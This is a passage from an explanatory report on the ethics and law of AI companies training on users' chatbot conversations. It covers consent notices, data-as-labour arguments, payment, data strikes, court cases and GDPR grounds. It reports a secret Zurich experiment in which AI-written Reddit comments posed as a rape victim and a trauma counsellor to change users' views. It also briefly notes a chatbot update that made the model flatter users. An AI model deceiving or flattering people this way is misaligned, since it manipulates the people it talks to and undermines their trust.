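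Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole in the rules on ethics review. One team can collect data from workers and release it without names, and another can then use it to study the workers. In one case, researchers used such datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a text. A single team doing both steps would need review, but when two teams split them, neither necessarily does. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition of a human subject and reviewing linked studies together.

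Chatbot companies divide the work in a similar way. They collect chats to provide a service, remove the names and then train on the text. The proposed amendment would not cover a company that keeps the chats to itself, but reviewing linked steps together would. Unlike in the annotation case, the first step is an ordinary service, as when a clinic keeps medical records. In a clinic, though, doctors' professional duties already govern that step.

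### Two experiments without consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in the News Feed, the page that shows friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), one at Facebook and two at Cornell University, wanted to know whether emotions spread through text alone. For some users, the software hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it hid a share of those that contained negative words. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

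People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote (0.1 percentage points), and their use of negative words rose by 0.04 percentage points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, which were just as small.

The researchers had not asked users first. They argued that users had accepted Facebook's data policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". After a public outcry, the journal's editor, Verma, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which he wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. He also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Cornell's review board had not overseen the project because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. Facebook later apologised and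 promised to revise its internal reviews, according to Nautilus.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended this kind of testing. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015), she described a mistake she calls the A/B illusion, in which people object when a company gives half its users version A and half version B, yet accept the company imposing an untested A on everyone. Her example in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) is an employer who wonders whether a letter telling staff what their colleagues save for retirement would make them save more. The employer is free to send the letter to everybody or to nobody. Sending it to a random half exposes staff to nothing the employer couldn't already choose for all of them, and it shows whether the letter helps.

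Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of a practice that affects the people in the test, where asking them first would spoil the result, not merely cause inconvenience. She also favours outside review and telling people afterwards, and thinks Facebook's researchers should have done both.

Her defence covers many tests of a new chatbot version. It doesn't cover much of the training described in this report, because asking users before training on their chats wouldn't ruin the data. Some users might write more guardedly if they knew, but companies already disclose the practice in their policies and settings. If the data were good only while users stayed unaware, that would be a reason not to rely on the disclosure.

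In the second experiment, the researchers did claim that secrecy was essential. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, covers 1,061 posts, or 478 after the team excluded those that had since been deleted. The Decoder reported 1,783 AI comments.

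Some comments used only the post. For others, a language model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The poster can award a mark to a comment that changes their view. Personalised comments earned a mark 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, so profiling made no clear difference. Human commenters earned one 3% of the time.

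The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The university judged the risks minimal and gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

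Reddit announced legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities, as Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported.

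The Belmont commission allowed researchers to hide some features of a study if disclosing them would ruin it, but expected them to tell people that they were joining a study. The Zurich team didn't tell people even that, though it could at least have asked the moderators first.

One part of the experiment comes closer to ordinary chatbot training. The team fine-tuned a model on forum comments marked as having changed someone's view, again without asking the people who wrote them. But the complaints that Retraction Watch reported were about deception and manipulation, not the use of these comments. The moderators even contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's work, which used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were and did not experiment on anyone. They cared most about whether researchers had acted on people or only observed them. By that standard, training on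 existing chats is less serious than either experiment, although chats, unlike the forum, are private.

### Is training just routine improvement?

Companies can object that research is the wrong comparison. A hospital may review its records to find out why infections spread on a ward, and it doesn't normally treat each patient as the subject of an experiment. Training on chats that went badly looks similar, because the company finds out where the product failed and fixes it.

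The Belmont commission distinguished research from practice, which it defined as help designed solely for the well-being of a particular patient or client. Training doesn't fit neatly into either category. The woman already has her letter when training starts, so the company isn't training the model for her in the way a doctor treats a patient. But the company is trying to build a better chatbot, not test a theory. The commission wrote mainly about medicine and explicitly declined to set policy for social experiments.

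The objection is a good reason not to have a review board examine every training run. Users may benefit from the next version, most training examples involve no deception, and a board would have little to add after seeing thousands of similar coding questions.

"Improvement" is a weaker reason for a chatbot company not to ask permission than it is for a hospital. A hospital that studies its own records still owes the patients confidentiality, and the results go back into their care. A chatbot company may send chats to outside contractors and use what it learns in a product sold worldwide. A patient who expects a hospital to use records to improve care has not agreed to anything like that. Whether a company needs permission should depend on the risk and the new use of the data, whatever the company calls the work.

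### One notice against the nine elements

Anthropic's notice of its 2025 change of terms is a real example to test. The table counts the announcement, the pop-up and the related help pages as one notice. This favors Anthropic, because many users who saw the pop-up probably never opened the announcement or the help pages.

| What the Common Rule requires | What Anthropic told users | Met? |
|---|---|---|
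| Purpose, duration and procedures | Training for safety, coding, analysis and reasoning; storage for up to five years | Mostly |
| Foreseeable risks | Advice to be careful with health records and financial details | Barely |
| Expected benefits | Better models for all users and better detection of harmful content | Yes |
| Alternatives | Switch training off or use an incognito chat | Yes |
| Confidentiality | User ID removed, sensitive data filtered or obscured; some staff may read chats | Yes |
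| Compensation or treatment for injury | No equivalent | Needed only above minimal risk |
| Whom to contact | A privacy contact, which European law requires | Presumably |
| Freedom to refuse or stop without penalty | Refusers keep the service; models already trained stay as they are | Mostly |
| Later use of de-identified data | De-identified chats may stay in training pipelines for up to five years | Partly |

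What Anthropic tells users is fairly good, but the main gap is risk. Its advice about what not to type implies that something could go wrong, but volunteers need to know what the risks are before deciding whether to take part. One sentence could explain that staff may read a chat, that filters miss things and that models occasionally repeat personal details.

The way users agreed is a bigger problem. Under the Common Rule, research subjects normally sign a consent form, although a review board can waive the signature for low-risk research. Anthropic's pop-up had the training switch already turned on, and a board would be unlikely to accept a consent form with the yes box ticked in advance.

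No notice to the user can fix one remaining gap: the landlord and the daughter never saw the pop-up.

### When asking is not enough

Some critics doubt that even a perfect notice would produce real consent. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe a "consent gap" between the uses of their data that people agree to and everything an AI system may later do with it.

The scope problem is that nobody can foresee everything a model will produce. A voice actor may agree to help build an audiobook narrator, but the same model could read out hate speech in the actor's voice. The temporality problem is that people consent once but the effects continue, because a company can't easily remove one person's influence from a trained model. The autonomy trap is that people who consent may help build systems that later limit their own choices, as when their financial records train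 a model that decides who gets a loan.

The scope problem is more serious for voices than for most chats. A model trained on millions of conversations does not normally impersonate the woman with the boiler, but she can't foresee what companies will use it for. The autonomy trap fits chatbots better. Users whose thumbs-up ratings fed into the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew had tried to improve the chatbot, but the update briefly made it flatter them.

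But unpredictability alone doesn't make consent worthless. Someone who joins a drug trial doesn't know who will eventually take the drug, or for what, and their consent still counts. Pistilli and Trevelin themselves point to a more achievable standard, under which consent means waiving particular expectations. The woman expects the company to use her message to write her letter, and she expects strangers not to read the message. A company can tell her which of these expectations it wants her to give up without predicting everything the model will write.

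Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet, face the same difficulty. One answer is broad consent. Under the Common Rule's version, researchers describe the types of study they may carry out, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover them. They explain what they will keep, for how long and who might use it. Unless they plan to give people details of each study, they must also warn them that they won't get those details and might have refused some of the studies.

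A chatbot notice that included that last warning would sound less inviting than "Improve the model for everyone," because it would tell users that the company may train models for purposes they would have turned down. The reasonable-person test would also limit how the company could use their chats. Someone who agreed to help with coding and reasoning would not expect the company to use her chats to train a companion character to keep people talking.

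Dynamic consent goes further by giving participants an online account where they can see how researchers are using their data, answer requests about new uses and change their earlier choices. Chatbot companies could offer this more easily than most biobanks, because their users already log in. Pistilli and Trevelin leave such consent models as an open question and warn that people who face constant requests stop thinking about them. A company could limit that by asking again only for a new kind of purpose, not for every AI model.

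Dynamic consent also depends on what happens to old data when someone changes her answer. Under the current opt-out rules, a user who objects to a new purpose could keep her past conversations out of it at Anthropic, but at OpenAI she could protect only what she types afterward.

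## Paying users, singly or collectively

A company could get every user's permission and still keep all the money their conversations help it earn. Some economists and activists think this is more unfair than training without permission. In their view, people who produce useful data are working, and companies should pay them or at least negotiate with them.

### From free labour to data as labour

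In the 1990s, the internet provider America Online (AOL) relied on about 15,000 volunteers, some of whom hosted its chat rooms. In 1999, seven of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether AOL owed them back pay. In *Free Labor*, Terranova (2003) treated the volunteers as one example of a much wider practice of free labour, which also included building websites, modifying software and taking part in mailing lists. She called this labour "enjoyed and exploited" at the same time. She thought people wanted to make things and talk to each other, and that businesses had found ways to make money from this rather than simply tricking them.

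Terranova set out to map this economy and proposed no wage. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for payment in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, and the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). Lanier and Weyl also co-wrote *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), a five-page paper for economists. It criticizes companies for treating data as capital that they gather and own, although users help create it. It argues that users then have little incentive to supply good data, the gains are shared unequally, and people become more afraid of automation. In a summary of the same title for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl added that paid data work could provide income and a sense of purpose if AI replaces many jobs.

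The incentive argument for payment is weaker for chatbot conversations than for most data. The woman who asked for a letter to her landlord already had a good reason to describe the boiler clearly. Payment might still persuade her to give the company things it doesn't receive now, such as a more careful rating or the last line as she softened it in her email program.

Kim and Vincent give the latest version of the view in *Are We Horses?* (2026). They ask whether people online are like horses that leave manure behind or like workers whose efforts help create value, and answer that scrolling, clicking and similar activities can be a "thin form of labor". They also think the important question is whether companies use the data on fair terms, rather than who owns it.

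### The argument in five premises

The claim that companies exploit their users can be laid out like this:

1. Companies gain from users' conversations.
2. Users do something like work when they produce those conversations.
3. Users get less in return than a fair deal would give them.
4. They get less because they are in a weak position or don't know about the deal, and not because they chose to give the data away.
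5. A company that gains in this way owes its users better terms, even if they come out ahead overall.

A deal can exploit someone and still leave them better off, which helps explain the last premise. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer explained how in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2005). After a blizzard, a hardware shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A customer who needs a shovel is better off paying $30 than going home without one, but worse off than if she had paid the normal price. Wertheimer calls this mutually advantageous exploitation. He counts the sale as exploitative if the shop takes an unfair share of what the two of them gain by trading.

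The claim that companies gain from training on users' conversations is the easiest of the five premises to accept. Programmers at Tencent accepted many more of their tool's suggestions after it had learned from their edits, and companies probably wouldn't train on chats by default if they gained nothing from it. But the gain comes from many conversations combined.

### She would have typed it anyway

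An obvious objection to calling users' conversations work is that users have their own reasons for writing them. A woman who asks a chatbot about her broken boiler would type the same words if the company deleted them a minute later. People generally think of work as something that takes effort and has a claim on their time, and chatbot users don't set time aside to generate training data.

Wertheimer discusses a case with the same structure, taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who called it harmless parasitism. A driver in thick fog follows the taillights of the car in front. The driver ahead would have had her lights on anyway and loses nothing. The case shows that one person can use another for his own benefit without making her worse off, so the fact that the woman would have typed her request anyway doesn't rule out exploitation. But it gives little support to paying wages, since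 few people would think that the driver behind owes the driver ahead money.

Chatbot users, unlike the driver, risk having strangers read what they share, and some of what they do is extra work. Choosing between two drafts, for example, requires reading both, which is much closer to an annotator's job than typing a request is. Miller reports in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts* that Kim and Vincent use the example of reCAPTCHA, a test that makes people prove they are human by solving small puzzles whose answers can train AI.

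Defenders of data as labour can also use "labour" to describe users' bargaining position, without claiming that chatting feels like work. Labour law exists largely because most workers need a job more than an employer needs any one of them, and because employers write open-ended terms. Users are in a similar position, since a company can do without any one of them, doesn't negotiate its terms of service, and can find new uses for old data. This definition of labour suggests remedies such as unions.

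The comparison is useful, but it exaggerates how little choice chatbot users have. Someone can switch off training in ChatGPT and keep using it, while a worker who refuses an employer's terms loses her wages.

### Is the service the pay?

Companies can reply that users already get something valuable. Lanier and Weyl accept that users now trade their data for free services, but ask whether this is the best trade possible. Wertheimer's reasoning implies that a chatbot's usefulness can't settle that question, just as a shovel's usefulness can't show that $30 is a fair price for it.

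To judge whether a deal is fair, Wertheimer suggests comparing it with what each side would have received in a competitive market where both were well informed. Asking who gains more doesn't help, because a surgeon who overcharges for a life-saving operation still gains less than the patient, who gets to live. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think the real data market is far from this standard because a few large companies buy most of the data, which economists call monopsony.

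The effect of monopsony on price is easy to work out. Suppose each piece of data is worth $v$ to the company, the company pays $w$ for it, and people supply $L(w)$ pieces at that price. The company's profit is

$$(v-w)\,L(w).$$

Raising $w$ brings in more data but costs more for every piece. Profit is highest where the two effects balance, which happens at

$$w = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,v.$$

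Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when pay rises by 1%. If many buyers competed, they would bid $w$ up towards $v$. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated the elasticity at around 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. At that figure, an employer using all its market power would pay about nine cents for each dollar of value. The result was surprising because workers on the site can easily switch to another employer's task.

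Those workers were closer to annotators than to users. For chatbot users, $\varepsilon$ is probably lower still, because they type their requests whether or not anyone pays them. The formula then gives a price near zero even if the data is valuable, so the fact that companies pay nothing for conversations is poor evidence that the data has no value.

Even a fair market might not pay users much. One person's conversations may add very little to a model, a question discussed in a later section. Several companies already compete for chatbot users, and more competition might lead to cheaper subscriptions or higher usage limits before it led to payments.

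The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) objects to the market test on the grounds that unequal information and pressure aren't always unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller has done nothing wrong. Universities charge students for knowledge the students don't have. This is a fair criticism of a test that demands perfect information, but an AI company's advantage can be more basic. Unlike the sandwich buyer, who knows she is buying a sandwich, some chatbot users may not know that they are supplying anything.

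### Volunteers and people who never noticed

Wertheimer thinks it would be odd to accuse a hospital of exploiting its volunteers just because it doesn't pay them. They know what they are giving and have decided to give it. A user who has read about the training setting and leaves it on because she wants the chatbot to improve is in the same position. Paying her would be generous, but the company doesn't exploit her by failing to.

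A user who never noticed the setting hasn't volunteered. Wertheimer has a separate category, nonvolitional exploitation, for cases that don't involve the other person's will at all, such as selling photographs of a person without her knowledge. The claim that users' weak position or ignorance explains what they receive is therefore true of only some users. How many is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

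If the problem is that users didn't know the terms, a company can fix it by asking for their consent properly, without paying them. Payment addresses a different complaint, that the terms offer users too little even if they understand them. Advocates of data as labour make both complaints, and the first is easier to prove.

Even if the terms are unfair, Wertheimer doesn't think it follows that the state should step in. Banning a bad deal can leave the weaker side with no deal. He makes a partial exception for a seller or buyer with a monopoly, who might offer better terms if the law forbade the worse ones. Whether that would happen here depends on how much companies need the data of users who would hold out for money.

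### Would payment tempt poor people to sell their privacy?

Some people oppose paying users for their conversations because it might lead mainly poorer people to sell their privacy. A few dollars a month matters more to someone behind on the rent than to a well-paid lawyer.

Medical researchers have argued for decades about a similar problem, whether and how to pay study participants. Grady, in *The Continued Complexities of Paying Research Participants*, calls these payments, which range from a few dollars to several thousand, ethically acceptable but "perennially fraught". The usual fear is undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people misjudge or ignore risks they would otherwise refuse. The bioethicist Neal Dickert says in Relias Media's *Ethics Corner* that he worries more when researchers use money to overcome people's concerns about risk.

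In 1999, Dickert and Christine Grady set out three ways of paying research participants. The table applies them to the letter about the boiler.

| Model | How researchers set the payment | What it would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Whatever it takes to recruit enough people | Nothing while enough others share for free; more if her chats are rare or revealing |
| Wage | A standard rate for unskilled work, with extra for discomfort | Pay for the time she spends comparing drafts, none for asking for her own letter |
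| Reimbursement | The cost of taking part | Almost nothing, since sharing costs her no money |

Dickert prefers the wage model, according to Relias Media's *Expert offers suggestions for standardizing subject payments*. That model suits chatbots better than the market model because a market price would be highest for conversations that are hard to get, including those about illness, debt and crime. People in trouble would get the largest offers to reveal it. Under a wage, a user would earn the same for comparing two drafts of a birthday message as for comparing two letters about her daughter's asthma, so she would have no financial reason to disclose more than she needed to.

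The payments would be small. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, a user who spent twenty seconds comparing two drafts would earn about eight cents. That seems unlikely to cloud anyone's judgement, which somewhat eases the concern about undue inducement, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that payments for data would replace income from lost jobs.

Refusing to pay is a poor way to protect people with little money. Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* argues that the remedy for exploitation in research is to pay people enough for the burdens they take on, since paying little or nothing doesn't reduce those burdens. Under the present defaults, poorer users already share their conversations unpaid unless they opt out. The objection is stronger against charging extra for privacy, because people short of money would then lose a protection that is now free.

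### How courts have treated similar claims

Four American cases tested parts of this argument before anyone brought it against a chatbot company. The closest is *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*. At the time, reCAPTCHA showed people two distorted words. Google already knew one of them and used it to check that the person was human. The other came from material that its software couldn't read, so anyone who typed it was transcribing text for Google. A woman who had typed such words to open a Gmail account sued, claiming that Google had got free work out of her by hiding what the typing was for.

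A federal court in California dismissed her claims in 2016. It noted that typing a word takes seconds and that she had received a free account, and it wasn't persuaded that a reasonable person would have refused had they known. A chatbot user seems to have a weaker claim to wages than she did, because a prompt gets the user an answer, while the second word was no use to her. But the user's complaint about secrecy seems stronger, because a prompt can reveal something about the person who types it, unlike a word from an old book.

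Volunteers for AOL sued the company in a federal court in New York in 1999. Their position resembled a job because they had shifts, filed reports on their work, and got free or cheaper accounts in return. van den Broek (2010) wrote in *From Terranova to Terra Firma* that the case had divided opinion about how companies manage digital labour. AOL settled in 2010 for $15 million, so the court never decided whether the volunteers had been employees. A claim by chatbot users under the same law would probably fail because nobody gives them shifts.

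Bloggers for the Huffington Post, a news site, tried a similar argument after AOL bought the site in 2011 for $315 million. They had written for free and wanted a share of the sale price. *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* (Ross, 2016) judged that their boycott had little practical effect but publicized arguments about fair pay for online writing. A court dismissed their lawsuit in 2012, largely because they had known from the start that the site wouldn't pay them.

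*Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about a patient's cells, is closer to the chatbot problem than the AOL case is. Doctors at the university's hospital in Los Angeles treated John Moore for leukaemia and removed his spleen in 1976. His doctor used his cells to develop a cell line, a population of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory, and the university patented it. Moore later found out and claimed a share of the profits.

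In 1990, California's supreme court ruled that Moore couldn't sue as the owner of the cells, so he had no right to the profit from them. The court ruled this way partly because it feared that ownership claims would hold back medical research. It did let Moore sue his doctor for failing to disclose the doctor's research and financial interests before asking for consent.

That split would suit many critics of training by default, who care more about permission than about money. But the court relied on a doctor's special duty to a patient, and an AI company has no such general duty to its users. Courts in these cases looked for a job, a promise or a duty of trust, and none of the cases supports the idea that people deserve payment simply because their contribution turned out to be valuable.

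### Who gets paid when platforms sell users' writing

People usually own the copyright in original text they write online, but to use a service they must accept terms that give the company a licence to use the text without paying for it. A chatbot company needs some licence just to store a message and send back an answer. The dispute is over what else the licence allows.

Users of the discussion site Reddit give it a permanent, royalty-free licence to their posts, which it can pass on to other companies. In 2024, Reddit agreed to let Google and later OpenAI use its discussions, with Google reportedly paying about $60 million a year. Before listing on the stock market that year, Reddit told investors that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total. It paid nothing to the people who had written the posts or to the volunteers who moderate them, though it let some of them buy shares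 at the offer price.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's technical questions, made deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Its contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse an answer if they credit the author and share the result under the same licence. Many contributors had been happy with those terms. After the OpenAI deal, some deleted or defaced their own answers in protest, and the site restored the text and suspended some accounts.

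The platforms have a case for keeping the money, since they paid for the servers for years, their terms allowed the deals, and contributors wrote to help each other without expecting to be paid. But contributors did expect other benefits, such as readers and a reputation. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes a "paradox of reuse", in which AI products answer questions with material from sites like these and send fewer visitors back to them. Contributors therefore risked losing readers under deals that paid the platforms for the material.

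The sales also show that users' writing can have a market price once someone has collected enough of it. Companies that collect chatbot conversations usually train on them rather than selling them, so the market price of those conversations is rarely known.

Book authors have done much better than Reddit's users. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, before lawyers' fees.

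Anthropic paid authors for pirating their books, not for training on them. The judge had already ruled that the training was fair use, which under American copyright law needs no permission, and authors whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned had no claim. The authors who were paid had registered their copyrights, which exposed Anthropic to very large damages for each book, and a class action let them press their claims together. They were paid because Anthropic needed to settle those claims, and the quality of their data had little to do with it. A chatbot user has usually registered no copyright and has given the company a licence.

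### Bargaining as a group

An individual user has no leverage to make OpenAI pay for their data. Ownership rights alone wouldn't change that, since a company could add a clause to its terms transferring the data, and most people would accept it without reading. Supporters of payment therefore tend to propose some kind of organisation to represent users.

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a group can pressure a company that depends on the group's data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply false or harmful data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer. Poisoning is hard to recommend for chatbots, because a model trained on deliberately bad ratings could give bad answers to people who have no part in the dispute.

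A data strike against a chatbot company would be unusually easy to join. ChatGPT's users could turn off the setting that allows training on their conversations and keep chatting, so the company would still have to serve them but couldn't train on what they wrote. Boycotting Facebook is harder because it means losing touch with people. Vincent and colleagues cite research in which users who had left a platform described relapsing, as if they had been addicted.

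The difficulty is numbers. Models gain less and less from each additional batch of data. Suppose the part of a model's error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$, where $N$ is the amount of data. If a fraction $f$ of the data disappears at random, that error grows by a factor of

$$(1-f)^{-b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.1, an invented but plausible value, losing 10% of the data raises the error by about 1%, losing half raises it by 7%, and losing 90% raises it by 26%. A strike by one user in ten would be exceptionally hard to organise, and it might still do no visible damage. It would affect companies such as Meta even less, because they already collect far more chats than they can train on.

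A smaller strike could do more, depending on who joined. Vincent and colleagues suggest recruiting heavy users or withholding a particular kind of data. For example, speakers of a language with few users, or nurses who correct a chatbot's medical answers, provide data that the company can't easily get from other people.

Strikers also have trouble undoing past training, because opting out usually leaves finished models unchanged. Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete models as well as data, but users can't. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

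A data union, as Posner and Weyl imagine it, would let users sustain a threat to withhold their data. Members might agree to keep training on their chats switched off until the company signed a contract, then switch it on together. Lanier and Weyl would also have the union vouch for the quality of its members' data, giving the company another reason to deal with it. They suggest that regulators consider a "minimum data wage". A union could also bargain over terms other than money, such as how long the company stores chats or whether it may use them for companion characters.

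A union of users would need members who stay when the company offers them a discount to leave. It might also need a change in the law. American unions can negotiate wages without breaking competition law because of an exemption written for employees, and users who jointly set a price for their data might not qualify. A data union called De Datavakbond started in the Netherlands in 2018, but no large chatbot company is known to have signed a contract with a union of its users.

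One kind of cooperative would hold copies of its members' data and decide who may use them and at what price. With chatbot conversations, however, the company that runs the chatbot already has the data, so the copies would mainly interest its competitors. That gives members some leverage, but it makes the cooperative more of a supplier to those competitors than a negotiator with the original company. The cooperative would also be selling information about other people mentioned in the conversations, such as a tenant's landlord.

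Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022), in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, propose a cooperative that uses its members' attention to put pressure on websites. Members label websites, for example as having cookie banners, and a program moves the sites they dislike down their search results. If enough people used it, those sites would lose visitors until they changed. The researchers built a prototype of the search tool. A similar tool for chatbots could steer members towards companies with better training terms without anyone having to negotiate.

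Users' protests have mostly failed so far. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities over new charges for access to the site's data, but Reddit kept the charges. Stack Overflow restored the answers that protesters had deleted. Hollywood's actors, who went on strike in 2023, won rules requiring consent and payment when studios make digital replicas of them. The actors had two advantages that chatbot users lack: they had an established union, and the studios could not make most of their films without its members.

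People who want to bypass the big companies can instead give their conversations to a public dataset that any developer may use, as WildChat's contributors did. In the OpenAssistant project, more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for training an open chatbot, and the organisers published the results in 2023. Donors are not paid and do not negotiate terms, but they choose to take part. Their conversations help small developers who have no users of their own to learn from, though the large companies can download the data too.

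## What the law requires

In the European Union and the United States, a chatbot company can usually train on adults' conversations without asking first. EU law forbids companies from using personal data without a legal ground, and companies argue that they have one for training. American federal law has no such general ban, so a company's main obligation is to keep its own promises. South Korean and Chinese law give consent a larger role. None of these systems requires a company to pay users for training on their conversations.

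### Three possible grounds in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who is identifiable from it. In the letter about the boiler, that means the woman, her daughter and her landlord. Truly anonymous text falls outside the regulation, but stripping names from a chat is itself a use of personal data, so a company needs a legal ground for that too. The GDPR lists six grounds, three of which could plausibly cover training.

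The first legal ground is consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance doesn't count, so a training switch that is already on, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, can't produce valid consent. The switch can be lawful if the company relies on another ground and offers it only as a way to refuse.

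Consent also can't cover everyone mentioned in a chat. The company has no practical way to ask the landlord, so even if it asked every user first, it would need a different legal ground for the other people users mention.

A company may also use data that it needs to carry out a contract. In a 2023 ruling against Meta, the Court of Justice held that the use must be objectively indispensable to the service. Training hardly fits that test, because a chatbot can write a letter for a user without later learning from it. In April 2023 Italy's regulator told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the ground for training and to rely instead on either consent or the third ground, legitimate interest.

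OpenAI chose legitimate interest, a ground that lets a company use data without consent for a purpose of its own, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. The law ranks no ground above another, although defenders of consent sometimes treat legitimate interest as a loophole. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, repeated in November 2026 that there is no ranking. Its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) warn companies against saving legitimate interest for a last resort or choosing it because it looks less demanding.

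### The three-step test

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass three tests, and the EDPB expects it to complete a written assessment before it starts processing the data.

The interest must first be lawful, clearly stated and real when the data is used. Improving a chatbot easily meets this condition. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' details to sponsors.

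The company must then need the data, meaning it could not reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Less intrusive options include hiring annotators to invent conversations, generating artificial ones, or using only volunteers' chats. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), suggests that developers who collect data from the open web consider artificial data and filter out what they don't need. A company that trains on private chats should arguably do at least as much.

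The tennis case gives supporters of opt-in a good argument at this step. The court pointed out that the association could have asked its members before selling their details. A chatbot company can ask its users just as easily, as Anthropic showed when it made existing users choose. A company's best reply is that asking isn't equally effective, because it yields less data from a narrower group. A later section covers the evidence on whether that is true.

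Last, the company must weigh its interest against the users', giving extra weight to children's interests. It has to consider how the training could affect users, whether they would reasonably expect it, and what safeguards it has added. A notice that users see does much more to change what they can expect than a line in a policy.

Nobody has to approve this assessment in advance. The company judges its own case, and a regulator may or may not check it later.

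Users also have a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. If a user objects for reasons relating to her particular situation, the company must stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. She needs no reason to object to direct marketing. The training switches in ChatGPT and Claude go further than Article 21 requires, since users can opt out without giving a reason. The exception that lets companies train on conversations a user has rated is harder to reconcile with Article 21, since a thumbs-down hardly withdraws an earlier objection.

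### Health and other sensitive data

The boiler letter is harder to use lawfully because it mentions a child's asthma. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and the person having plainly made the information public, but not legitimate interest.

The 2023 ruling against Meta made this stricter. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data without separating them, the ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Users often discuss illness, sex and politics in their chats. A company that trains on those chats without explicit consent has to find another exception or remove all the sensitive data, which no filter does perfectly. This is probably the weakest part of the companies' legal position in Europe, and it explains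 why they care so much about the amendment described below.

### Opinion 28/2024

In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the board how these rules apply to AI models. The commission is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes much of the commission's work on AI as voluntary talks with companies before they launch a product. These talks can fix problems early, but they leave few public decisions for users to rely on.

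The board replied that December with Opinion 28/2024, which companies welcomed. The law firm article *EU privacy regulators confirm that legitimate interest is a valid legal basis* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2024) stressed that legitimate interest can be the legal basis for both training and releasing a model, given suitable safeguards. The opinion sets out the three-step test but does not approve any company's practice. Euronews (2024) reported that it leaves national regulators room to reach their own conclusions.

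The opinion also addresses whether the GDPR still applies to a model once training ends. Companies often argue that it doesn't, because the model holds no personal data. The EDPB (2024) left regulators to check such claims case by case, and listed methods a company could use to support them, such as limiting the personal data it collects and testing whether anyone can extract it from the model. A model counts as anonymous only if such extraction is very unlikely, whether someone attacks the model directly or asks it questions.

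If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, order it to delete the data or, where milder measures won't work, order it to delete the model. But if the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not automatically make its later use unlawful, so the company could pay a fine for how it got the data and still keep using the model.

### Meta in Cologne, OpenAI in Rome

The first big test was Meta's plan to train AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU who did not object, starting on 27 May 2025. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop it.

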